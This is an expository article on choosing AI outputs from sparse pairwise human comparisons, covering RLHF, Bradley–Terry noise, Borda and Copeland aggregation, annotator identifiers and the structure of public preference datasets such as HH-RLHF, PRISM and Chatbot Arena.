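# Choosing AI outputs from one or two pairwise comparisons per voter

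## Voters, outputs and what one comparison reveals

Preference-based training methods adjust an AI model to people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two possible responses and picks the better one. The developer collects many of these picks and changes the model to produce more responses like the ones people chose. When people disagree, this works like an election, with the people as voters and the possible outputs as candidates, and training settles which outputs win. For that reason, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

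When people vote on AI outputs, the candidates are all the texts a model could write, and a voter may have compared only two of them. A ranked ballot in politics, by contrast, orders all the candidates. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) estimate that current practice yields about one bit per voter, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The problem is to find the output that serves a whole population best from one or two such answers per person. This is sometimes possible, but in other cases that few answers per person are not enough, however many people vote.

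### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a second model, called a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The reward model is often built from the language model with a small extra layer at the end, and developers adjust it until the outputs people chose tend to get higher numbers than the outputs they rejected. Finally, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

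Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach to train simulated robots and Atari players before it was applied to chatbots. Their contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to answer. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip. The team chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some domains. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired 40 contractors to rank between four and nine outputs for a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. They acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and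 the researchers.

A popular variant, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), does without the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that one can write the reward for an output in terms of how much more likely the tuned model is to produce it than the original model was. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO uses the same data and the same assumption about how people choose, so the voting problem remains.

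RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use to train a model after its initial training. According to Lambert, they also use instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while RLHF is used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people can want different things in both areas.

### Utility, welfare and noisy choice

Utility is a number for how good an output is for one voter. Social welfare, the average utility over all voters, measures how good the output is for the population. In an example from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), one output has a utility of 2 for every voter, and another has a utility of 3 for half the voters and 1 for the other half. Both have a social welfare of 2, so welfare alone gives no reason to prefer either, but someone who dislikes inequality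 would choose the first.

Averaging people's scores requires that a 2 mean the same thing for each person. Lambert treats this as an assumption, and no amount of comparison data can prove it. Theorists usually adopt a common scale, such as 0 to 1.

Voters do not report utilities. They pick, and not always consistently. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual description of this: a voter with utility u prefers x to y with probability

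1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The choice sharpness β measures how reliably a voter picks the output with the higher utility. A voter who assigns utility 0.8 to x and 0.3 to y picks x about 73% of the time when β = 2, more than 99% of the time when β = 10, and half the time when β = 0. For a given β, only the difference in utility affects these probabilities, so comparisons can never show whether a voter likes both outputs or hates both.

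*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how noisy such answers are. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when their first answer had been "much better" and 59% when it had been "slightly better". Bradley–Terry predicts a difference in this direction, since a larger gap in utility should make choices steadier, but 75 repeats from ten people are too few to be sure of the difference. If each answer independently lands on the person's usual side with the same probability p, agreement is p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% then corresponds to p = 0.8, so one answer in five would differ from the person's usual choice.

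Research in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model in two ways. A theorist may model each voter's choices separately, based on that voter's own utilities. Standard RLHF instead fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all voters' answers, treating the reward as a shared utility. Under ideal conditions, this ranks outputs by their Borda scores, meaning how often each beats a randomly drawn rival.

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure how much welfare a decision can lose because it rests on picks instead of utilities. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable social welfare to the welfare of the chosen output, so a distortion of 1 means that no welfare is ever lost. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two outputs, a and b, and a vote that splits 50–50. The voters who chose a barely prefer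 it and value both outputs at about 0.5. The voters who chose b strongly prefer it and value b at 1 and a at 0. Welfare is then about 0.25 for a and 0.75 for b. A rule that breaks the tie in favour of a loses a factor of 3, and breaking it in favour of b is no safer, because the strong preferences could just as well have been on the other side.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the measure to AI training and modelled voters' choices with Bradley–Terry noise. In the example just described, noise helps because voters' error rates depend on how strongly they feel. Voters who barely care would split about evenly between a and b, while the others would nearly always pick b if the noise is small relative to their preference, so b would win about 75% of the comparisons instead of tying.

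### Ranking, rating or comparing

A developer who wants to know more about each voter can ask for a full ranking. Ten outputs have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so a ranking of ten carries up to log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. It answers all 45 pairwise questions, but many of those answers follow from others, since a voter who ranks x above y and y above z must also rank x above z. Ranking takes more effort than a single comparison because the voter must read and keep in mind ten texts that may each be a page long. A ranking also doesn't show how strongly the voter prefers one output to another.

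Ten ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 hold up to 23.2 bits, and a 5 next to a 2 looks like a strong preference. But people use scales differently. If one person gives a 4 to anything acceptable and another keeps it for something exceptional, their average reflects the raters' habits as well as the quality of the outputs. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) proposes a correction based on each person's distribution of scores across many items, which a single rating per person can't provide.

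In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Agreement between experts, on a measure from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when the researchers built each expert's ranking from comparisons and 0.697 when they built it from ratings. The experts gave far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. These were trained experts in one narrow field, so the size of the gap may not carry over to chatbot responses.

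Ratings are still useful, though. Zhao and colleagues needed them to set an absolute scale, because comparisons alone give an order with arbitrary units. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) shows that even if every rater's scale is off in an arbitrary, unknown way, some methods that use the scores always outperform any method that uses only the rankings they imply. This gives developers a reason to keep scores they already have, but it does not show that asking for scores is better than asking for comparisons.

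A single comparison takes voters the least effort to answer but gives the least information, at most one bit. If 90% of voters would give the same answer, one more voter's answer gives less than half a bit on average. Many interfaces collect slightly more by offering options such as "much better" or "about the same", but Lambert notes that developers often reduce these to a win or loss before they train the reward model.

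### Why one answer per person can be enough

One bit per person is far too little to learn what any particular person wants, but it can be enough to learn about a population. Opinion polls rely on this. A pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen people one yes-or-no question can estimate the share of "yes" in the whole country to within about three percentage points. With 10,000 people the margin falls to one point, and it hardly depends on the size of the country.

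Noise in the individual answers does not prevent this, but it does mean that more voters are needed. Suppose 60% of voters favour x and each answer has a 20% chance of being a slip. The expected share for x is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The slips pull the result towards 50% without changing which output is ahead, and anyone who knows the slip rate can work back to 60%. Bringing the poll's margin of error down to the size of x's lead over an even split would take about 100 voters with accurate answers and about 270 with the slips.

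For some kinds of noise, one answer per voter is enough to measure social welfare, even though no voter reports a utility. Gölz and colleagues cite a model by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each voter's utilities add up to 1 and the voter names an output with probability equal to its utility. A voter with utility 0.7 for x and 0.3 for y names x with probability 0.7. Over many voters, the share of votes for x approaches the average utility of x, which is its social welfare.

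A poll's accuracy depends on the number of people in a random sample, so the method can fail when a few people supply many of the answers. A thousand answers from forty contractors don't represent a population as well as one answer from each of a thousand randomly chosen voters. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as those who had. This is reassuring about similar contractors, but the researchers said more work was needed on broader groups of users.

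### Identifiable and estimable

A developer may be unable to determine a quantity because there are too few voters or because the quantity is not identifiable. Adding voters solves only the first problem. A quantity is identifiable if the answers from unlimited voters would determine it, which means that any two populations that differ in it would answer differently.

Social welfare often fails this test. In the Bradley–Terry model, choice probabilities are not linear in utility gaps, and doubling a voter's gap less than doubles how far their probability moves from 50–50. Take β = 2 and two towns. In the first, x is better by 0.5 for 64% of voters and y is better by 1 for the other 36%. Output x wins about 51% of comparisons, although y has higher average utility. In the second, x is better by about 0.02 for every voter and again wins about 51%. With one comparison per voter, no number of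 voters would be enough to distinguish the two towns, even though the right choice is y in the first and x in the second. More generally, Halpern and colleagues state that unless the link between utility gaps and choice probabilities is linear, win rates alone cannot reliably identify the output with the highest welfare, even when there are only two outputs.

Ge and colleagues proved that one comparison per voter does identify the welfare-maximising output if utility is a weighted sum of an output's features and the developer can choose which pairs to ask about.

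Even an identifiable quantity may take too many voters to estimate in practice. The number of voters needed to get within a given error is called the sample complexity. Detecting a 51 to 49 lead for x takes roughly 10,000 voters, and detecting a 50.1 to 49.9 lead takes nearly a million. If the required number of voters doubled with every added feature, a description with 100 features would require more than 10³⁰ people. Ge and colleagues therefore also prove that their sample complexity is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the accuracy demanded. This rules out exponential growth, but the number of voters required could still be large.

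### Two meanings of anonymity

Papers on this subject often call voters or data "anonymous", a word with two unrelated meanings. In voting theory, anonymity is a fairness condition that requires the rule that picks the winner to count everyone's vote equally. Conitzer and colleagues define it to mean that the outcome stays the same if two voters swap ballots. They add that developers might sometimes want to break this condition, for instance to give experienced evaluators more weight.

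In alignment papers, "anonymous" usually describes the data. Ge and colleagues write that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping annotator identifiers, so nobody can tell which answers came from the same person. "Unlinked" is a clearer word for this, because data can link a person's answers without naming the person. For example, a secret paper ballot with several questions still shows that the same voter answered yes to the first and no to the second. Swapping two whole ballots doesn't change the count, but cutting all the ballots into strips and mixing the strips removes the record of which votes came from the same person.

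Suppose half the voters in one population want formal, short answers and half want casual, long ones. In another population, half want formal, long answers and half want casual, short ones. Both populations split 50–50 on tone and 50–50 on length, so we can tell them apart only if the data links each voter's two answers.

Unlinked data can also undermine anonymity, the fairness condition that a voting rule treat all voters equally. If one annotator answers 500 comparisons and another answers one, a rule that treats all answers alike gives the first person 500 times the weight of the second. Without a record of who gave each answer, a developer cannot detect or correct the imbalance.

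## What preference datasets record about the people who answered

Ge and colleagues' estimate of one bit per voter assumes that datasets keep no annotator identifiers and that developers treat every comparison as independent. The assumption about independence fits the documentation of the main datasets well. The assumption about identifiers fits some older data but not most newer public releases, and even the developers of the older data often knew which annotator had given each answer.

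### From forty contractors to thousands of voters

OpenAI's InstructGPT data from 2022 are old, but they show how much a small group can contribute. About 40 contractors ranked outputs for 33,207 training prompts, or roughly 830 prompts each if they shared the work equally. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so a typical contractor supplied between 5,000 and 30,000 comparisons. Contractors also scored each output from 1 to 7 and could mark ties, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties before training the reward model. To save money, they usually had only one contractor judge each set of outputs, which makes it hard to see where contractors disagreed.

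In the same year, Anthropic released its HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole dataset, they averaged more than 6,000 answers each. Workers could also show how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers left out the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

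The published HH-RLHF data do not show which worker gave which answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of annotators as 115. However, Anthropic's demographic survey covered 115 general workers and another 28 "select" workers, so the true number is probably at least 143.

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has far more voters and far fewer answers from each. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), by LMSYS, which then ran the site, reported about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in the first three months, an average of fewer than three per address. Addresses correspond only roughly to people, since a household can share one and a traveller can use several. LMSYS published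 33,000 of the conversations, and according to Arena, each record includes an anonymised user ID.

The site has since grown, and a July 2025 release contained 140,000 conversations. Voters can now also reject both replies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for these data, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and a joint rejection as 0. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show whether the voter preferred the other reply or rejected both.

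Researchers built the newer datasets to study disagreement, and they kept each person's answers linked together. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. Every rating has a pseudonymous ID that links it to a profile of the participant.

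For Meta's larger Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 choices from 3,603 annotators in five countries, each time asking for the best of four replies. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. In 44% of cases, the annotator also explained the choice in writing.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the most recent of these datasets, *PRISM-X*, by bringing back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and linking their new answers to their old profiles. Participants ranked four models, rated them from 0 to 100 and chose between the models' opening replies, giving 67,821 judgements in all.

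| Dataset | People | Answers | Answers per person | Published links between a person's answers | Ties or strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | 33,207 rankings | About 830 rankings on average | None; OpenAI did not release the data | Ties collected, then dropped |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | At least 115 | 169,352 comparisons | Over 6,000 for the most active 20 | No | Strength collected, then dropped |
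| Chatbot Arena, first release (2023) | 19,000 addresses | 53,000 votes | Under 3 on average | Yes, for 33,000 conversations | Ties |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 sets of rated replies | Median 19 | Yes | Scores from 1 to 100 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 choices from four | Median 67 | Yes | Written reasons for 44% |
| PRISM-X (2026) | 530 | 67,821 judgements | About 128 on average | Yes | Rankings and scores from 0 to 100 |

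### Collected bits and used bits

Of these datasets, only Chatbot Arena's first release comes close to one bit per person, with fewer than three votes per address. The others collected far more per person. Choosing one reply out of four conveys up to two bits, so the median Community Alignment annotator may have supplied as many as 134 bits. An InstructGPT contractor who ranked nine outputs supplied up to 18.5 bits on a single prompt. Ge and colleagues note that many datasets already record how strongly people feel.

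Developers often have identifiers too, at least while they are collecting the data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and tested whether a reward model trained on four groups could predict the fifth group's answers, which required knowing who gave each answer. Bai and colleagues knew which workers gave the most answers.

"One bit per voter" does, however, roughly describe what standard training uses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe the usual assumption that each label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences. Under that assumption, 67 answers from one person are treated as if they came from 67 different people.

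Without identifiers for the people who answered, two very different kinds of dataset look the same. Suppose half of a population always prefers formal answers and the other half always prefers casual ones. One developer asks 100,000 randomly chosen people for one comparison each, and another asks 40 randomly chosen people for 2,500 each. Both end up with a file of 100,000 rows. In the first file, the share for formal answers will almost certainly be within half a percentage point of 50%. In the second, the share depends on which 40 people the developer picked, and about one time in four the split will be 60–40 or more lopsided.

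An answer may also reveal little about the person because the options are too similar. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday prompts, using two dimensions from research on global values: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus concern for economic and physical security. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four replies from one model contained none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security. A voter who wants such a reply cannot express that preference by choosing among the four.

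To see how much this matters, the researchers had an AI judge pick whichever reply best matched a given value, then trained models on its choices. With PRISM's original replies, the trained models barely moved towards the value. When a single model wrote four deliberately different replies to each prompt, the fine-tuned models beat the versions without fine-tuning about 70–90% of the time. Because the AI judge stood in for human voters, the experiment measures what a model can learn from the options, not what people want. Identifiers would not have helped with the original replies, because the missing options were never shown.

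### What goes wrong when comparisons count as independent

The simplest problem is that each label counts as one vote, so an annotator who gives 1,000 labels gets 1,000 votes. Imagine that the 20 busiest HH-RLHF workers chose the longer reply 60% of the time and the other 123 chose it 30% of the time. With 80% of the answers coming from the busy group, longer replies would win 54% of comparisons. If every worker counted equally, they would win 34%. Training on the pooled answers would therefore favor longer replies, even though most workers usually chose shorter ones.

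A developer with identifiers can correct this by dividing each answer's weight by the number of answers that person gave. But people who answered only once or twice then have as much influence as people who answered hundreds of times, even though their averages are noisier. Limiting each person's contribution in advance avoids the problem, and PRISM did this by asking each participant for six conversations. OpenAI accepted at most 200 prompts from any one customer, which kept a few customers from dominating the prompts but did not balance the contributions of the contractors who judged the answers.

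Repeated answers also make results look more precise than they are. Two answers from one person tend to be more alike than two answers from different people, so the second adds less information about the population. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

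The number of answers divided by the design effect is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. If 1,000 annotators give 100 labels each, with a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 100,000 labels are as informative as about 16,800 independent ones. Error bars that ignore this are too narrow by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of 5.95.

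A mild difference in taste is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. If half the annotators choose the longer reply 61% of the time and the other half choose it 39% of the time, the correlation is about 0.05. The actual figure varies with the question. It should be low when annotators judge whether a reply answers the prompt at all, and higher when they judge tone or politics.

If the same 0.05 applied to real datasets, Chatbot Arena's first 53,000 votes would be worth about 49,000 independent ones, assuming that each address is one person and that everyone voted equally often. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings would be worth about 780 because they came from only 40 people. More rankings from those contractors would hardly help, since the total can never exceed 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800. This limit applies to learning what a population prefers. Extra rankings on new prompts can still greatly improve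 a reward model of what those 40 people prefer.

Analysts can get realistic error bars by grouping answers by person, as Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did when they tested whether different kinds of people raise different topics with chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared two ways of calculating error bars for the site's rankings. The bootstrap redraws the data at random many times, and the sandwich method uses a formula designed to tolerate some errors in the model. Either can allow for repeat voters, but only if the analyst keeps each voter's votes together when redrawing or grouping the data, which requires an identifier for each voter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes more generally that confidence intervals from a Bradley–Terry model are valid only if the model's assumptions hold.

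Votes can also depend on earlier votes by the same person. In the newer LMArena interface, a visitor can keep voting in the same session, and both models in the next round receive the previous winner's reply as context (Arena, 2025). Someone who prefers a chatty reply in the first round will then compare two continuations of a chatty conversation. HH-RLHF and PRISM conversations also continue from the reply the person liked best.

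### Pairs cut from one ranking

The comparisons in the InstructGPT data depended on each other in a more mechanical way. In a ranking of nine outputs, the order of the eight neighbouring pairs determines the order of the other 28. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training data at the expense of predicting new judgements. Each output appeared in several pairs, so the model could adjust to the same text up to eight times in one pass.

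Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one ranking together and process them as a single training example. For a prompt x with K ranked outputs, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

−(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Here r is the reward model's score, y_w is the output the contractor preferred in a pair, y_l is the other output, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The sum runs over all the pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2, stops a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. The method also saves computation, because the reward model processes each of the nine outputs once instead of processing 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report that the overfitting disappeared and that the model became much better at predicting judgements outside its training data.

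This fix accounts for dependence within a ranking, but not for dependence between rankings by the same person. A contractor who ranked outputs for 1,000 prompts still has ten times the influence of one who ranked them for 100. A loss that averages over each person's rankings before averaging over people could correct this, but a developer would need to know which rankings came from whom.

### Reasons for leaving identifiers out

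Privacy is the most serious reason to drop identifiers. People tell chatbots about their health, families and politics. If a reader recognises who wrote one conversation, an identifier lets them find all of that person's other conversations in the dataset. Replacing names with random codes does not remove this risk, and detailed profiles increase it, because few people share the same age, religion, country of birth and job.

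This is a reason to ask for consent and to be careful about what to publish, but it doesn't require a developer to destroy the links. The PRISM participants gave informed consent, and those who returned for PRISM-X agreed to have their new answers linked to their old ones. A developer can also keep the links private and use them only for training and calculating error bars.

A compromise for public data is to publish answers in pairs, with a new random code for each pair. Readers could then see that two answers came from one person without being able to collect everything that person wrote. This would preserve much of what matters here, since Ge and colleagues' results on the spread of opinion need only two linked answers per voter. It would also hide who had answered most often, so the developer would have to limit or reweight heavy annotators before publishing.

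Simplicity is a weaker reason for leaving out voter identifiers. An identifier is one more column in a file, and training code can ignore it. On open websites, though, asking visitors to log in will put some of them off. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a site that still ties every vote to a verified account. People vote there on computer-generated 3D objects, and the operators flagged 31 of 8,096 users for votes that differed sharply from everyone else's.

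Identifiers may also help find inattentive voters. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that a careless vote often looks like a vote on two replies that are hard to tell apart. Comparing one user's overall ranking of models with other users' rankings may reveal more. But such checks can also flag honest people with unusual tastes, and a developer who removed them would delete disagreement that the data should record. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether each annotator answers consistently, which avoids penalizing minority views but also requires knowing who answered.

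The remaining reason is the assumption that everyone shares one standard. If people wanted the same thing and differed only through random slips, it would hardly matter who gave which answer. Some evidence suggests that this is a reasonable approximation. In the five-group test, OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of new choices by contractors from the groups they had trained on and 69.6% of those by contractors from the group left out, so training on a group's choices helped only slightly in predicting that group's new ones. However, all the contractors had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, which would tend to make them alike. In PRISM-X, adapting a model to each person brought only a marginal gain over training on everyone's pooled answers.

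The assumption looks worse when the subject is values. PRISM participants rated the importance of various chatbot qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. They broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. But they were divided over whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

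Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in what people chose as well as in what they said. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, and for each of 20 prompts they showed each person replies that expressed different values. In every country, a substantial share of people leaned towards each combination of the two value dimensions. Part of this spread must be chance, because each person's position on a dimension is based on only about seven choices. Separating chance from lasting differences between people requires repeated answers from the same individuals.

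## Reward models trained on pooled comparisons

In standard training, the fit acts as the voting rule that settles disagreements between voters. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each output any score, the fitted model ranks outputs by their Borda scores, or how often each beats a randomly drawn rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

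### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda score

Take one prompt and a finite list of outputs. For each comparison, the developer draws two outputs at random, picking output z with probability q(z), and asks a random voter. Let W(y, z) be the win rate of y against z, with 1/2 for an output drawn against itself. With unlimited answers, the Bradley–Terry fit chooses the scores r that minimise

L(r) = −Σ q(y) q(z) W(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

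where the sum runs over all ordered pairs and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

A small change in r(y) affects only the terms that contain y. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and W(z, y) = 1 − W(y, z), so the slope of the loss is

∂L/∂r(y) = q(y) Σ_z q(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − W(y, z)].

At the minimum, this slope is zero for every output. Therefore

Σ_z q(z) W(y, z) = Σ_z q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, and the right side is the fitted model's prediction of that score. The model must match each output's average win rate, though it may get individual win rates wrong.

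We now show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Define f(t) = Σ_z q(z) σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every output, and it increases with t because every term does. The Borda score of y equals f(r(y)), so the output with the higher Borda score has the higher reward.

The proof requires the loss to have a minimum. The loss has none if one output wins all its comparisons, because it keeps falling as that output's score grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw all outputs equally often and add a small penalty for large scores. The penalty adds another term that rises with the score, so the proof still works.

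The equation linking actual and predicted averages is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper on tournament results, in which Ernst Zermelo assumed that a single set of scores had generated the data. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda's rule in 2009, and Rajkumar and Agarwal explored similar results in 2014. Siththaranjan and colleagues extended the result to hidden context, their term for anything that affects an answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as the voter's identity.

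Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved a matching result for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. The higher an output's Borda score, the more training raises its probability relative to the original model. An output that the original model almost never wrote can therefore have the top Borda score and still be rare after training.

This derivation does not use voter identifiers. One unlinked answer from each of many voters is enough to find the Borda winner, but that output may not have the highest social welfare.

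Pooling has affected real reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which workers judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. The model trained on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 3.7% of cases, the model trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%. The conflict here was between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of voters, but pooling the data hid it in the same way.

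### A compromise that lowers welfare

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda scores and average utilities give the same ranking if each voter's departures from the average are independent from one output to the next and follow the same distribution for every output. The result excludes some unusual distributions. Random slips could meet these conditions, but a lasting taste for long answers does not, since a voter who likes one long answer more than average will probably like the next one more than average too.

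Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths. The example has three equally large groups of voters, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

| Group | Utility of short | Utility of medium | Utility of long | Chance of picking medium over short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 | 73.1% |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.7% |
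| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| All voters | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 50.3% |

Medium summaries have lower social welfare than both short and long ones. But they beat short ones by about 50.3% to 49.7%, and by symmetry they beat long ones by the same margin, so they have the highest Borda score and the highest reward.

This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the utility gap grows. Voters who want short summaries prefer them to medium ones by 3 points of utility, which moves their choices 45 percentage points away from an even split. Each of the other two groups prefers medium by only 1 point, but that moves their choices by 23 percentage points, or 46 for the two groups together. Their combined 2 points of utility therefore slightly outweigh the first group's 3.

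With such a small margin, the result depends on how noisy the voters are, even when their utilities stay the same. At β = 2, medium wins 58.8% of its comparisons with short. At β = 0.5, it wins only 47.6%, and training would favour short and long summaries instead. At β = 1, a developer would need about 100,000 comparisons of medium with short to detect medium's lead.

Some people would choose the medium summary on purpose, since it gives everyone a utility of 1 while a short summary gives two thirds of voters nothing. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring outputs with broad acceptability, and note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. But whether standard training selects medium depends on the noise level, not on any weighing of fairness against welfare.

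A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the same effect on divisive outputs. They numbered the outputs from 0 to 1. For outputs below 0.8, every voter's utility equalled the output's number. For outputs from 0.8 up, half the voters had a utility of twice the number and the other half had a utility of zero, so average utility kept rising with the number. But the Borda score dropped from about 0.9 for outputs just below 0.8 to about 0.5 for outputs above it. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores and ranked the outputs with the highest average utility well below the top.

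### How the choice of rivals changes the winner

The Borda score of an output also depends on what people compare it with. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the voters give outputs x, y and z utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Output y has the highest average utility, at 5, compared with 4.5 for x and 4 for z. The developer draws x and y equally often and z rarely. Output y gets the highest reward when z makes up 2% of the draws, but x gets the highest reward when z makes up 4%.

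The change happens because output y beats x with only 50.2% of the votes, while x wins 57.5% against z and y wins 52.0%. As z is drawn more often as the rival, x gains on y, and it overtakes y when z reaches about 3.7% of the draws. Collecting more answers would not prevent this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Such a small share of z is enough only because x and y are almost tied.

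In practice, the rivals are usually outputs that a language model happened to write. The model may write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and each version counts as another rival. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours. This correction keeps the rewards stable when someone adds a near-duplicate, but the developer must decide how to measure the distance between two texts.

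Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to see whether this matters for real opinions. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%), estimated each group's utility for each option from its answers, and calculated what pairwise comparisons would have produced.

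When all options were drawn equally often, the third option had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Shifting a fifth of the draws between options changed the Borda winner.

The researchers chose that question as an illustration, so their wider count is more informative. Across 1,519 Pew questions, a change in the sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the draws was enough. Most rankings were stable, but a sizeable minority depended on the sampling, which has nothing to do with what people want. These figures rest on estimated utilities rather than comparisons made by respondents, and they treat everyone in a political group as alike.

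### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

A developer with several voters' answers to the same pair can replace them with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this and treat the size of the majority as noise. Training on majority choices changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many rivals they beat by majority. In the derivation above, every win rate becomes 1 or 0, so an output's average win rate becomes the share of rivals it beats. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a Bradley–Terry fit to majority labels follows the Copeland rule.

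Suppose 55% of voters rank three outputs in the order a, b, c. Another 40% rank them b, c, a, and the last 5% rank them c, b, a. Output a beats each of the other two by 55 to 45, and b beats c by 95 to 5. Under Copeland, a comes first with two wins. Under Borda, b comes first because its average win rate against the other two is 70%, compared with 55% for a.

Output a is the Condorcet winner, which means a majority prefers it to each rival. Copeland always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one, but standard training on pooled answers does not always do so.

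That doesn't make Copeland better for welfare, because a majority label doesn't show how strongly anyone feels.

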